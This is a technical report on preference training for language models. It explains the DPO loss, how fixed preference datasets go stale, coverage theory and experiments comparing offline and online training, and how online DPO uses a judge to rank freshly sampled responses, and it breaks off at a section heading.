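# Fixed preference pairs or online generation with a judge: how to choose when preference data is scarce or out of date

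## The two ways of getting preference data

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers take pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked, and adjust the model to favour the better kind. Suppose a team has 5,000 such pairs, written by last year's model and marked by people, and now has a new model to train. It could train the new model on these pairs as they stand. Or the new model could write fresh responses during training, and a person or another model could rank them immediately. The existing pairs are already paid for, but the responses in them came from the old model. Fresh responses come from the model being trained, though their usefulness depends on how good the ranking is.

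A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses, one *chosen* (the better) and one *rejected* (the worse). The *policy* is the language model being trained. The *reference model* is a frozen copy, usually of the policy at the start of training, and the training loss uses it to measure how far the policy has moved. A *judge* ranks or scores responses. It can be a human rater, a language model prompted to compare two answers, or a *reward model*, which is trained on preference pairs to give a response a numerical score.

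### The DPO loss

Teams with a fixed set of preference pairs often train on it with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived this loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* from an older, more complex procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The DPO formula is easiest to understand by starting with RLHF.

RLHF begins by fitting a reward model. It usually assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

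P(response 1 beats response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Once the reward model fits the pairs, the developers train the policy to make this quantity as large as possible:

average score of the policy's responses − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The *KL divergence* measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the reference model's. One can estimate it by sampling responses from the policy, computing the log of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and averaging the results. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy favours responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The number β sets how heavily training penalises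 this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

DPO gets rid of the separate reward model with some algebra. For any score r, the policy that maximises the quantity above is known exactly. It is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by a constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Turn that around and the score becomes a function of the policy:

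r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π is the policy, π₀ the reference model, x the prompt and y the response. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is hopeless in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair, with y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

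loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

The first logarithm measures how much more probable the chosen response is under the policy than under the reference model, and the second measures the same for the rejected response. Their difference, times β, is how much more reward the chosen response gets than the rejected one when the policy is treated as a reward model. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that methods of this type solve the same problem as RLHF with the same data.

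Suppose β is 0.1. Compared with the reference model, the policy's log-probability for the chosen response is 2 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher, making that response about 7.4 times as probable. Its log-probability for the rejected response is 3 nats lower, making that one about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.622, the loss is −log 0.622, or about 0.474. At the start of training, when the policy and reference model are identical, every pair has a margin of zero and a loss of about 0.693.

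The gradient, which sets the direction and size of the next update, raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It is scaled by β and by a weight of σ(−margin), which here is σ(−0.5), or about 0.378. The weight was 0.5 at the start, and it would be 0.622 if the policy had preferred the rejected response by the same margin. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly therefore affect the update most, while pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect.

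β matters more here than it may seem. For the policy to give the chosen response a 90% chance of being the better one, the margin has to reach about 2.2. With β at 0.1 that takes a gap of 22 nats between the two log-ratios; with β at 0.5, a gap of 4.4 is enough. A small β therefore leaves the policy room to travel a long way before the loss flattens out.

The loss also depends only on the gap. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 1 nat and the rejected one's falls by 6, the margin is the same 0.5. The probability they lost has gone to other responses, and the pair contains no information about whether those are any good.

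DPO still penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, but only implicitly, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. The KL divergence is an average over responses sampled from the policy, and DPO on fixed pairs never samples any. A team that wants to know how far its policy has moved therefore has to generate responses and measure the divergence on them.

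The DPO loss has no term for who wrote the two responses or when. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, count this as an advantage because the same loss works on pairs from any source. They caution that no theorem guarantees how much a fall in the loss raises the expected reward. The loss on 5,000 stored pairs can fall substantially while the new model's answers improve little.

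### Who wrote, when, and who labelled

People usually call the team's first option "offline" and its second "online". Each word runs together three choices that a team can make separately.

Preference data can differ in who wrote the responses. Data are *on-policy* if the model in training (the policy) wrote them and *off-policy* if another model or a person did. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, apply a strict version of this definition, in which both responses must come from the policy as it is at that training step. Under this version, pairs from the starting model become off-policy after the first update. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, use the same criterion.

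Another choice is whether to collect the labels before training starts, in batches between rounds, or at every step.

The source of the preference labels can be chosen independently of the source of the responses. For example, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) keeps the prompts and responses of UltraFeedback, a public dataset built with the help of GPT-4, but replaces the preference labels with those of PairRM, a model that ranks pairs of answers.

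A reward model can label a response that the policy has just written, but the label is based on a standard the model learned from older pairs. If the team trained it on last year's 5,000 pairs, that standard is a year old.

### Four common arrangements

| Arrangement | Who writes the responses | When the labels come | Who labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded dataset | Other models, or people | Before training, sometimes long before | People or a model, as the dataset's makers decided |
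| Pairs generated once | The starting model | Before training | The team's own raters or judge |
| Repeated rounds | The policy as it stands at the start of each round | Between rounds | Usually a model, sometimes people |
| Fully online training | The current policy | At every training step | Almost always a model |

Downloaded preference datasets vary widely. Gao and colleagues list several public ones. WebGPT, an OpenAI question-answering project, has about 20,000 comparisons rated by people. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, has 170,000 chats in which a model gave two replies and a person marked the better one. SHP has 385,000 human preferences between answers that people wrote. Open-Hermes-Preferences has roughly a million pairs ranked by the model PairRM. *LIONs* (2024) points to large differences between such datasets in the quality and variety of prompts, the models that wrote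 the responses, the judges and the number of pairs, which makes it hard to know in advance whether any one of them is good enough.

In the original DPO recipe, Rafailov and colleagues generate pairs once from the starting model, which also serves as the reference model. It generates two responses to every prompt, people label them, and training follows. They acknowledge that in practice one would rather reuse a public dataset. If the model that generated the dataset's responses is available, they use it as the reference model. Otherwise, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses, so that the reference model at least resembles the unknown model that generated them.

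The team's 5,000 pairs don't fit neatly into one category in this table. They were pairs generated once for last year's model, but they are in effect a download for the new model, since a different model wrote them.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes training in repeated rounds, often called iterative DPO. The developers first fit a separate preference model to their existing pairs. In each round, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the developers use the preference model to select the two responses with the strongest predicted preference between them. Under Bradley–Terry, these are the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. Ordinary DPO on those pairs updates the policy, and the next round starts from the updated policy. Each round typically gets its own share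 of the prompts, so a team with 6,000 prompts and three rounds would use 2,000 in each.

In fully online training, each round is a single step. The policy generates responses, the judge ranks them, and the loss updates the policy before the next prompt or batch.

Other combinations are possible. A team can relabel old responses and train on them as a fixed dataset, which changes only the labeller. It can also mix stored pairs with new ones, or have a judge label another model's responses during training, though Guo and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both describe this last option as rare.

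### What "offline" and "online" mean from here on

Researchers define "online" and "offline" differently, which affects how their results should be read. Guo and colleagues call training online if the current policy writes the responses and a judge labels them as they are produced. Gao and colleagues consider only whether the feedback comes in real time, and admit that the terms "lack a unified definition". They also report that some researchers class RLHF with a fixed reward model as offline, arguing that a frozen model cannot substitute for the people whose preferences it learned.

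In *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), online means that the developers can keep collecting preference data during training. By that standard, a team that fits one reward model to its 5,000 pairs and then spends a month generating responses and scoring them with that model would still be offline. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) describes a stricter ideal online setting, in which a person gives feedback on every response, but calls this usually infeasible because of the cost.

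Lanchantin and colleagues treat the distinction as a matter of degree. A copy of the model generates the responses, and the developers update that copy every *s* training steps. When *s* = 1, the training is online. When *s* is infinite, the copy never changes, and they call the training offline. The starting model therefore generated every pair in their offline case, which puts it in the second row of the table. In another paper, "offline" may mean training on a downloaded dataset of responses from ten other models, so "online beats offline" would be a different claim there.

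In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort methods by who wrote the training text and treat offline versus online as a related but separate distinction. That separation is worth keeping, so this report uses the following terms. *Fixed* or *offline* data means pairs whose responses and labels both exist before training starts and do not change during it, whoever wrote them. *Online generation* means sampling new responses from the current policy during training and labelling them immediately. *Semi-online training* falls between the two, with responses generated by a copy of the policy that lags the current one by up to s steps. Training in repeated rounds is semi-online with a large s. *On-policy* and *off-policy* refer only to who wrote the responses. On-policy here includes responses from a recent copy of the policy, which is looser than the strict definition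 but closer to what teams do.

### Scarce data and stale data

The team may have two different problems with its pairs, and they call for different repairs.

Data are *scarce* when there are too few pairs to show what the team wants across the prompts that matter to it. This is usually because people have to read and compare the answers, which takes money and time. No fixed number of pairs makes data scarce. Five thousand pairs is a quarter of the WebGPT comparisons and about 3% of HH-RLHF, but it may be plenty for a model that answers refund requests if every pair concerns those requests, while the same number would be sparse if spread over everything people ask a general assistant.

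Data are *stale* when the pairs no longer fit the model, the standard or the users, however many pairs there are. The new policy may never write answers like those in the file, good or bad, so ranking them correctly has little bearing on what it does write. The standard may have changed. If the team wanted thorough answers last year and wants short ones now, many of the labels favor the wrong answer. Users' requests may also have changed, for example from help with essays to mostly code.

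If the model has changed since the data was collected, the team can keep the prompts but needs new responses and labels. If the standard for judging responses has changed, the team can keep the old responses too and replace only the labels. If the users have changed, the team has to start from new prompts. Online generation addresses the first problem directly, but it doesn't address the other two unless someone also updates the judge or the prompts.

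Scarcity and staleness also make each other harder to fix. A team that downloads more preference pairs gets responses written by other models and judged by someone else's standard. A team that fits a reward model to its own 5,000 pairs can use it to label a million fresh responses, but all of those labels derive from the same 5,000 human judgments. Zhang and colleagues cite the data processing inequality, a result from information theory which implies that passing data through a learned preference model cannot increase the information in the data. A judge trained on other people's labels does add new information, though its rankings may not match the team's preferences.

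## How a fixed preference dataset goes stale

### Responses the model would no longer write

Suppose last year's model often gave customers the wrong refund deadline. In many of the team's 5,000 pairs, the chosen response has the right deadline and the rejected response has the wrong one. The new model nearly always gets the deadline right, but it sometimes promises refunds that the company doesn't give. Many of the old pairs train it to avoid a mistake it now rarely makes, and none of the 5,000 contains its new mistake.

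Guo and colleagues divide this mismatch into two parts. The *initial shift* is the difference between the model that wrote the dataset and the policy at the start of training. The *gradual shift* is the difference between the policy at the start and the policy later in the same run. It arises in every run because each update changes what the policy would write, so it affects even pairs that the starting model wrote, which have no initial shift. The team's pairs have both shifts. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses first, as in the original DPO recipe, reduces the initial shift but not the gradual one.

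Guo and colleagues also measured an initial shift. They took responses that GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, wrote for a public dataset, and had PaLM 2-S, a newer Google model, answer the same prompts. GPT-2 Large assigned clearly lower probabilities to PaLM 2-S's responses than to its own. The comparison seems to use the log-probability of the whole response, which falls with every added token, so a difference in length could explain part of the gap.

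Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) report the cleanest test of the gradual shift in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model as judge. One version generated new pairs in each of five rounds. The other trained five times on the pairs from the first round, which the starting model had written, so there was no initial shift. The version with new pairs made large gains in win rate and reward score, while the one with fixed pairs levelled off early and got worse after its first pass. Some of that decline may be overfitting from seeing the same pairs repeatedly, which the experiment can't separate from the effect of the shift.

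They ran a similar comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and scored it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate (adjusted for the advantage of longer answers) started at 32.0%. Three passes over fixed pairs raised it to 41.3%, and three rounds of new pairs raised it to 45.4%. Stale responses therefore lowered the final score by about four points, but training on the fixed pairs still achieved most of the improvement. After a single round of new pairs the win rate was only 39.8%, so their advantage appeared from the second round onwards. The fixed pairs gave slightly higher scores on some other tests, including ARC, which asks science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

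Online generation repairs both shifts, since the responses come from the policy as it currently is.

### Labels from an old standard and prompts from old users

If the team used to prefer thorough answers and now prefers short ones, a reward model trained on the old labels will still give higher scores to thorough answers, even when the responses are new. The policy may even end up further from what the team wants, because online generation lets it keep moving toward responses the judge scores highly. If the judge is a prompted language model, the team can rewrite its instructions, as Guo and colleagues did when they asked for shorter responses. A reward model has to be retrained on new labels from people.

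Stale prompts are easier to overlook. Online generation usually means generating new responses to a stored list of prompts. If users now ask for code but the stored prompts ask for essays, the team will learn nothing about the policy's code, even if the judge ranks the essays well. Some of the improvement may carry over to code, but the team can measure how much only by using prompts that resemble current requests. A rough check is to mix 200 old prompts with 200 recent ones, remove the dates, and ask a person or a simple classifier to tell them apart. If the guesses are little better than chance, the old prompts are probably still usable.

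There is much less evidence about changes in users' prompts and people's values than about stale responses. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that both change, but they studied only the change in responses. They took their training and evaluation prompts from the same datasets, so they didn't test what happens when users start asking for something else.

### Why the training loss doesn't show it

A team can't identify stale pairs by their loss at the first training step, because the policy and the reference model are still identical. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5, regardless of who wrote it or whether it contains a response that the model would write once in a thousand attempts or once in 10⁶⁰.

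The comparison with the reference model also leaves out preferences the new model already has. Suppose the new model assigns the response with the right refund deadline a log-probability 20 nats higher than the response with the wrong one. It has little left to learn from that pair. But the margin counts only changes from the reference model, which has the same 20-nat preference, so the pair starts with the full weight of 0.5. With β at 0.1, the gap has to grow by about another 22 nats before DPO gives the right response a 90% probability of being preferred.

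Later in training, the loss can fall even when the pairs are stale, because the policy only has to separate two stored texts to lower it. That skill has little to do with writing good answers. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used their trained policies as classifiers on a fixed set of pairs. Policies trained on the fixed pairs ranked 60% to 70% of them correctly, while policies trained online ranked slightly under 50% correctly, no better than guessing, but wrote better responses. Even among the policies trained on fixed data, accuracy on the pairs had almost no correlation with the quality of their responses.

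A held-out set taken from the same file doesn't solve this, because its pairs are just as old as the training pairs.

### How both responses can lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. When that happens, the lost probability moves to responses outside the pair.

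*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with only three possible responses. Each response has two numerical features: (1, 0) for A, (½, ½) for B and (0, 1) for C. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and turns the scores into probabilities. Both weights start at 1, so every response starts with a score of 1 and a probability of one third.

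Now suppose the dataset contains only A and B, and people preferred B. DPO moves the weights in the direction of B's features minus A's, which is (−½, +½). After enough steps the weights might be 0 and 2. The scores for A, B and C are then 0, 1 and 2, which give probabilities of about 9%, 24% and 67%. The rejected response, A, has lost most of its probability, and the chosen one, B, has lost some too. The probability of C, which nobody labelled, has doubled.

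This is good if the second feature really is what people like, because C is then the best of the three and DPO has found it without an example. Song and colleagues argue that this is how DPO can improve on a dataset with no excellent responses. If the features have little to do with quality, or if the responses share no features, the data contain no information about C, and C gains probability only by accident. In a real model, the probability goes to some of an enormous number of unlabelled responses, and the team has to read samples to find out which.

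Some fall in log-probability is also to be expected in any case. If the starting model wrote the pairs, the average change in log-probability over all the chosen and rejected responses estimates minus the KL divergence of the starting model from the trained policy. Since that divergence can't be negative, the responses must on average lose probability as soon as the policy moves, and the chosen ones can gain only if the rejected ones lose more.

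Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the chosen responses fell in all their experiments, most steeply with fixed data. They had first fine-tuned the starting model on those same responses, which raised their probability and left it further to fall. They also note that other researchers found smaller declines on other data.

Some preference pairs are much more likely than others to lower the probability of the chosen response during training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) ranks the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, which measures the similarity between the chosen and rejected responses. Training on the highest-scoring pairs sharply lowered the probability of the chosen responses, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. This pattern held for every model tested, whereas other similarity measures did not identify the harmful pairs. In the high-scoring pairs,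 the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. New pairs can also contain very similar responses, so a falling chosen probability is a reason to inspect the model's output but doesn't by itself show that the data are stale.

### What the coverage results prove

*Coverage* is how far the responses in a dataset include those that the current policy, or a better one, would produce. Song and colleagues measure it, for pairs that the reference model wrote, by a ratio that also appears in the DPO loss:

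π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

If the trained policy writes some response a thousand times as often as the reference model that generated the dataset, that response is a thousand times rarer in the dataset than in the policy's output. Any error about the response therefore counts a thousand times more in the policy's output than in the dataset.

*Global coverage* requires a limit on this ratio for every possible policy and every response, while *partial coverage* requires one only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that DPO on fixed pairs needs global coverage to guarantee a good result, but that partial coverage is enough for RLHF if the reward model's scores stay within fixed bounds.

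The proof for DPO again uses three responses, but the reference model never generates the third. Suppose DPO learns the quality of the first two almost perfectly, underestimating each by 0.01. Dividing by a β of 0.1 turns this into a shortfall of 0.1 in log-probability, so the two responses together have a probability of e⁻⁰·¹, or about 90%. The remaining 10% goes to the third response. Because the reference model gives that response a probability of zero, the KL divergence is infinite. DPO can't correct this because the third response appears in no preference pair. RLHF would sample it about one time in ten, and the KL penalty would apply.

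When the coverage conditions hold, the shortfall from the best achievable result (reward minus the KL penalty) is at most on the order of

DPO: C_global × √ε  
RLHF: C_partial × √ε

where ε is the average squared error in the learned rewards and each C is the limit on the ratio above. C_partial is never larger than C_global and can be far smaller.

Taken literally, global coverage is unachievable in practice, because C_global has to be at least as large as the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. The theorem therefore shows that DPO can fail badly even with accurate training data, but not how often it does. The guarantee for RLHF can be weak too. With scores between −1 and 1 and a β of 0.1, the KL divergence may be as high as 20 nats, and Song and colleagues concede that C_partial can grow exponentially with the divergence.

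Their experiments suggest that drift is part of the problem in practice. They trained with DPO on fixed pairs and added a KL penalty computed on new, unlabelled responses from the policy, a method they call HyPO. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% with plain DPO to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Full RLHF had a higher win rate than either. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% with HyPO, compared with 28.4% with DPO. HyPO training used no judge or new labels.

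Song and colleagues did not analyse DPO with fresh labels, but Kim and colleagues did in January 2026, for DPO in repeated rounds. Their idea, which they call the coverage improvement principle, is that coverage improves as training proceeds. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the target, so its responses are more informative about the target and the next update has a smaller error.

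To bring the error in the policy's parameters down to ε, the number of pairs required is on the order of

fixed pairs from the starting model: C / ε²  
new pairs each round: the larger of R² / ε² and C × ln(R/ε)

C measures how poorly the initial responses cover the target in the worst case, and R is the largest distance between the starting parameters and the target's. If C is 10,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formulas give 1,000,000 fixed pairs compared with about 39,000 new ones. These figures leave out constants and some logarithmic factors, so only the difference in scale is meaningful. Kim and colleagues establish the requirement for fixed pairs by constructing an unfavourable starting model, so it is also a worst case.

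The proof makes strong assumptions. People's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model. The policy must be a *linear softmax*, which scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features, as in the A, B and C example. Some setting of the weights must reproduce the target exactly. The judge must also label according to people's true preferences. If the judge is flawed, the policy converges on the judge's preferences instead.

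The batch size matters most to a team with little data. Both routes need roughly C pairs before they can learn much, and online generation has an advantage only after that. C depends on the target policy, which nobody knows in advance, so a team can't work out whether 5,000 pairs are enough for a first round. Kim and colleagues also show that well-designed fixed data can help. Mixing equal numbers of samples from the policy and from a distribution chosen before training removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds. Computing that distribution requires known features for every response, and this requirement is much harder to meet for a language model than in the theory.

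### Tang and colleagues' experiments

In 2024, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran experiments to find the cause. Their models were small even then, and the sizes of the effects they measured are now mainly of historical interest. But few researchers have analyzed the problem so carefully, and the order of their tests is still a good guide.

They used four public datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and comparisons from Chat Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on each dataset to stand in for human judgment, and used it to relabel the pairs. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, a second preference model, the same size as the policy, learned from the same relabelled pairs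 and then judged new responses from the policy.

Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two log-ratios towards a set value, and expected DPO to behave similarly. The golden model scored each policy by comparing its responses with those of a fixed, strong opponent on 2,048 prompts.

Online runs use more computation than offline runs, so Tang and colleagues compared response quality at equal KL divergence from the starting model. In both, quality first rose as KL divergence increased and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimization. At equal KL divergence, the online policies were generally better. Their best results were also higher on all four datasets, most clearly for summarisation and helpfulness. The offline runs had the advantage of a search over learning rates, regularisation and training length, while the online runs used a single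 setting.

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because it uses more varied responses. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. With the pairs in their original order, the result matched the online run, as expected, because the updates were the same. When they shuffled the pairs, the policy did little better than with the original fixed dataset, even though the prompts, responses and labels were unchanged.

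Performance held steady with a little shuffling but dropped considerably with more. A policy can evidently learn from responses by a slightly older or newer version of itself, which is why semi-online training is possible.

This result is hard to explain with the coverage theory, because shuffling the pairs leaves coverage unchanged. The order of pairs has no effect in the proofs by Song and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, because both proofs assume a policy that already fits the data well. Real training, however, processes the pairs one batch at a time. If a pair from the end of the online run appears in the first batch, it compares two responses that the starting model would hardly ever write.

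Coverage explained more under other conditions. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that only raises the probability of the winning response, the shuffled data did about as well as online training. When they scaled policies up to 11 billion parameters on three tasks, the gap between shuffled and online data narrowed on two of them. The gap between the original fixed data and online data closed more slowly. Today's models are far larger, and we can't tell from these experiments whether the gap would eventually vanish.

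Chat Arena was an exception throughout. Shuffled data came much closer to online training there, and with the winner-only loss the original fixed pairs matched online training or did slightly better at high KL. Tang and colleagues suggest that imitating the winning responses may be enough for this dataset. It may also be enough for a team whose stored responses are better than its model's.

Another possible reason was that the old responses weren't good enough. To test this, Tang and colleagues had the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, write both responses to every prompt. They then labelled the pairs with the golden model. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the starting model. Refreshing a dataset with responses downloaded from a stronger model may therefore not help much, although other experiments have had better results with such data.

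Tang and colleagues also found that the online judge was more accurate on the policy's new responses than any policy used as a classifier, but its accuracy fell over the run as the responses moved away from those it was trained on. The judge went stale even though the responses were generated online, and they think this partly explains the eventual decline in quality.

Keeping the responses close to the starting model's was the only change to the fixed data that reliably helped. Pairs with one response from the starting model and one from an early online policy (after 800 steps) worked much better than pairs from the 800-step and 4,000-step policies. Widening the difference in quality between the two responses didn't help when both were far from what the starting model would write. The original dataset was also hard to beat, because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the starting model on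 all the dataset's responses, so their offline runs began with very little shift between the data and the model. A team with last year's pairs and a new model would probably start with a larger shift.

### Checking a dataset before training on it

To measure the initial shift, a team can compare the likelihood of its stored responses with that of the model's own:

1. Take a few hundred prompts from the dataset and have the new model answer each one several times, at a sampling temperature of 1.
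2. Compute the log-probability of every response under the new model, including the stored chosen and rejected ones, and divide by the number of tokens. Without this division, long responses look unlikely merely because they are long.
3. Compare the whole distributions as well as the averages, since half the dataset may fit the model well and the other half badly.

Suppose the model's own responses average −0.5 nats per token and the stored ones −1.2. Over 200 tokens the difference adds up to 140 nats, which makes a stored response about 10⁶¹ times less probable than a typical sample of the same length, so the model would effectively never write it. If the averages are −0.5 and −0.55 and the distributions overlap, the initial shift is small. There is no established threshold between these two cases. A high likelihood can also be misleading, because a model that saw a public dataset during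 its earlier training may assign its responses high probability from memorisation.

Repeating the measurement at checkpoints during training shows the gradual shift. If the loss falls while the chosen responses become steadily less likely and the KL divergence rises, it's time to stop training and read the model's outputs.

To check whether the labels are still right, which likelihood doesn't measure, the team can draw 200 pairs at random, hide the old labels, shuffle the order of the responses, and have people label them again under the current guidelines. Two people should label each pair, because raters disagree even when the standard hasn't changed. If the new raters agree with each other on 80% of pairs and with the old labels on 70%, the ten-point difference is a rough estimate of label drift. With 200 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of around six points, so a three-point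 difference would be weak evidence of drift.

A language model can do the relabelling more cheaply, but its agreement with the old labels needs a different baseline. Guo and colleagues found that two large Google models agreed with human labels on only 69% to 73% of pairs across three standard datasets. If a prompted judge agrees with 70% of last year's human labels, that is about what one would expect with no drift. The disagreements are often more useful than the percentage. If the old label favours the longer response in nearly all of them, the team knows that the preference for length has changed.

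## How online generation with a judge works

### One training step

A team whose stored responses no longer resemble its model's can keep the prompts and have the model answer them again. In the simplest version of online DPO, a training step goes like this:

1. Draw a prompt from the list.
2. Sample K responses to it from the current policy, where K is at least 2.
3. Have the judge compare or score the responses.
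4. Pick two of them and mark the better one as chosen and the other as rejected.
5. Compute the DPO loss on this pair, exactly as for a stored pair.
6. Update the policy, and use the updated policy for the next prompt.

In practice, each step handles a batch of prompts. Guo and colleagues used 128 prompts per step, sampled two responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.9, and set β to 0.1.

The policy's weights affect this loss by setting the probabilities inside the logarithms and by influencing which responses are sampled, and therefore which pair the judge labels. Guo and colleagues let the gradient flow only through the probabilities. They put a *stop-gradient* on the sampling and the judging, so the update treats the two responses and their label as constants, as if they had come from a fixed dataset.

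This makes the method simple. The judge doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be a person or a model available only through an API. The software can also compute the gradient exactly. In RLHF, the objective depends on the weights through the sampling, so the software has to estimate the gradient from sampled scores, often with another model in memory to reduce the noise. But an online DPO update doesn't account for how it will change the policy's next responses, and that effect appears only when the policy samples again.

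The reference model usually stays fixed, but some developers occasionally replace it with the current policy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* whenever the gap between a pair's two log-ratios reaches 1/β^(1−c), for a constant c between 0 and 1. With β at 0.1 and c at 0.5, the threshold is about 3.2 nats, which keeps each pair's weight in the gradient between 0.42 and 0.58. The KL penalty then limits only how far the policy moves from the latest reference model, so the policy can still end up far from where it started.

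### Comparing two responses or scoring each one

A *pairwise* judge reads two responses together and picks the better one, while a *pointwise* judge scores one response at a time. A prompted language model can do either, but a reward model normally gives scores.

Guo and colleagues used a pairwise judge. They prompted it with the criteria, the context and the two responses, and asked it to answer "1" or "2". They then rescaled the probabilities it assigned to these two tokens to add up to one, which gave a degree of preference as well as a winner.

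Pairwise judges often favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. To cancel this *position bias*, Guo and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Suppose the judge gives response A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, so A wins. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the average is 0.5, and the results show only position bias. Comparisons also need to be run in both orders when the judge gives a verdict without probabilities. If the verdict changes with the order, the pair is a tie.

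Averaging removes the bias completely only if position helps the first response by the same amount in both orders. It also doubles the number of calls to the judge. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 12 calls for four responses and 240 for 16, whereas a pointwise judge needs one call per response. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which can't happen with scores. This is why developers who sample many responses per prompt mostly use reward models.

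### Choosing the pair

Suppose a customer wants to return a jacket after 40 days, but the company's deadline is 30. The model being trained writes four responses, and a reward model scores them.

| Response | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gives the 30-day limit and offers an exchange that the company allows | 1.8 |
| B | Gives the limit politely | 1.1 |
| C | Gives the limit after a long preamble | 0.9 |
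| D | Promises a full refund | −1.4 |

Four responses make six possible pairs. The most common choice is to pair the best response with the worst, here A over D, which trains the policy not to promise refunds that the company doesn't give. A over B would train it to offer the exchange. B over C would train it to skip the preamble, if the judge is right.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 3.2 points between A and D means that a rater would prefer A to D about 96% of the time. A rater would prefer A to B 67% of the time and B to C 55% of the time. But the DPO loss includes only the label, so it pushes B and C apart as hard as A and D, even though the judge scored B and C almost equally. The main argument for pairing the best response with the worst is that a wide gap makes the label more reliable.

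The argument weakens as the number of samples grows. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) raised the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200 for four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and kept choosing the best and the worst. On AlpacaEval 2, the extra samples brought no steady improvement, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse.

To find out why, they picked seven points in each prompt's distribution of scores: the highest, the lowest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They trained a separate policy for each of the 21 possible pairings. Pairing a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected one two below generally gave the best results. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pairing reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest.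 When the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was only 34.6%.

The problem seems to be the rejected response. The policy rarely generates anything like the worst of 200 responses, so making it rarer changes little, and it is easy to tell apart from a good answer. Pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss of the pairings whose losses Xiao and colleagues plotted, but not the best policy, and they suspect overfitting. They instead pair the best of all n responses with the worst of a random five. With this rule, extra samples did help, up to a point. The worst of five only loosely approximates a response two standard deviations below the mean, since with normally distributed scores it averages only about 1.2 below. They generated all the pairs before training, so the result hasn't been shown to hold when the policy generates new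 responses at every step.

A team with four or five samples per prompt can therefore pair the best response with the worst without much worry. It can also avoid unnecessary sampling. *BEACON* (2025) starts with 3 responses to a prompt and keeps sampling, up to 16, only while another response seems worth the extra computation.

### Ties, and groups that are all right or all wrong

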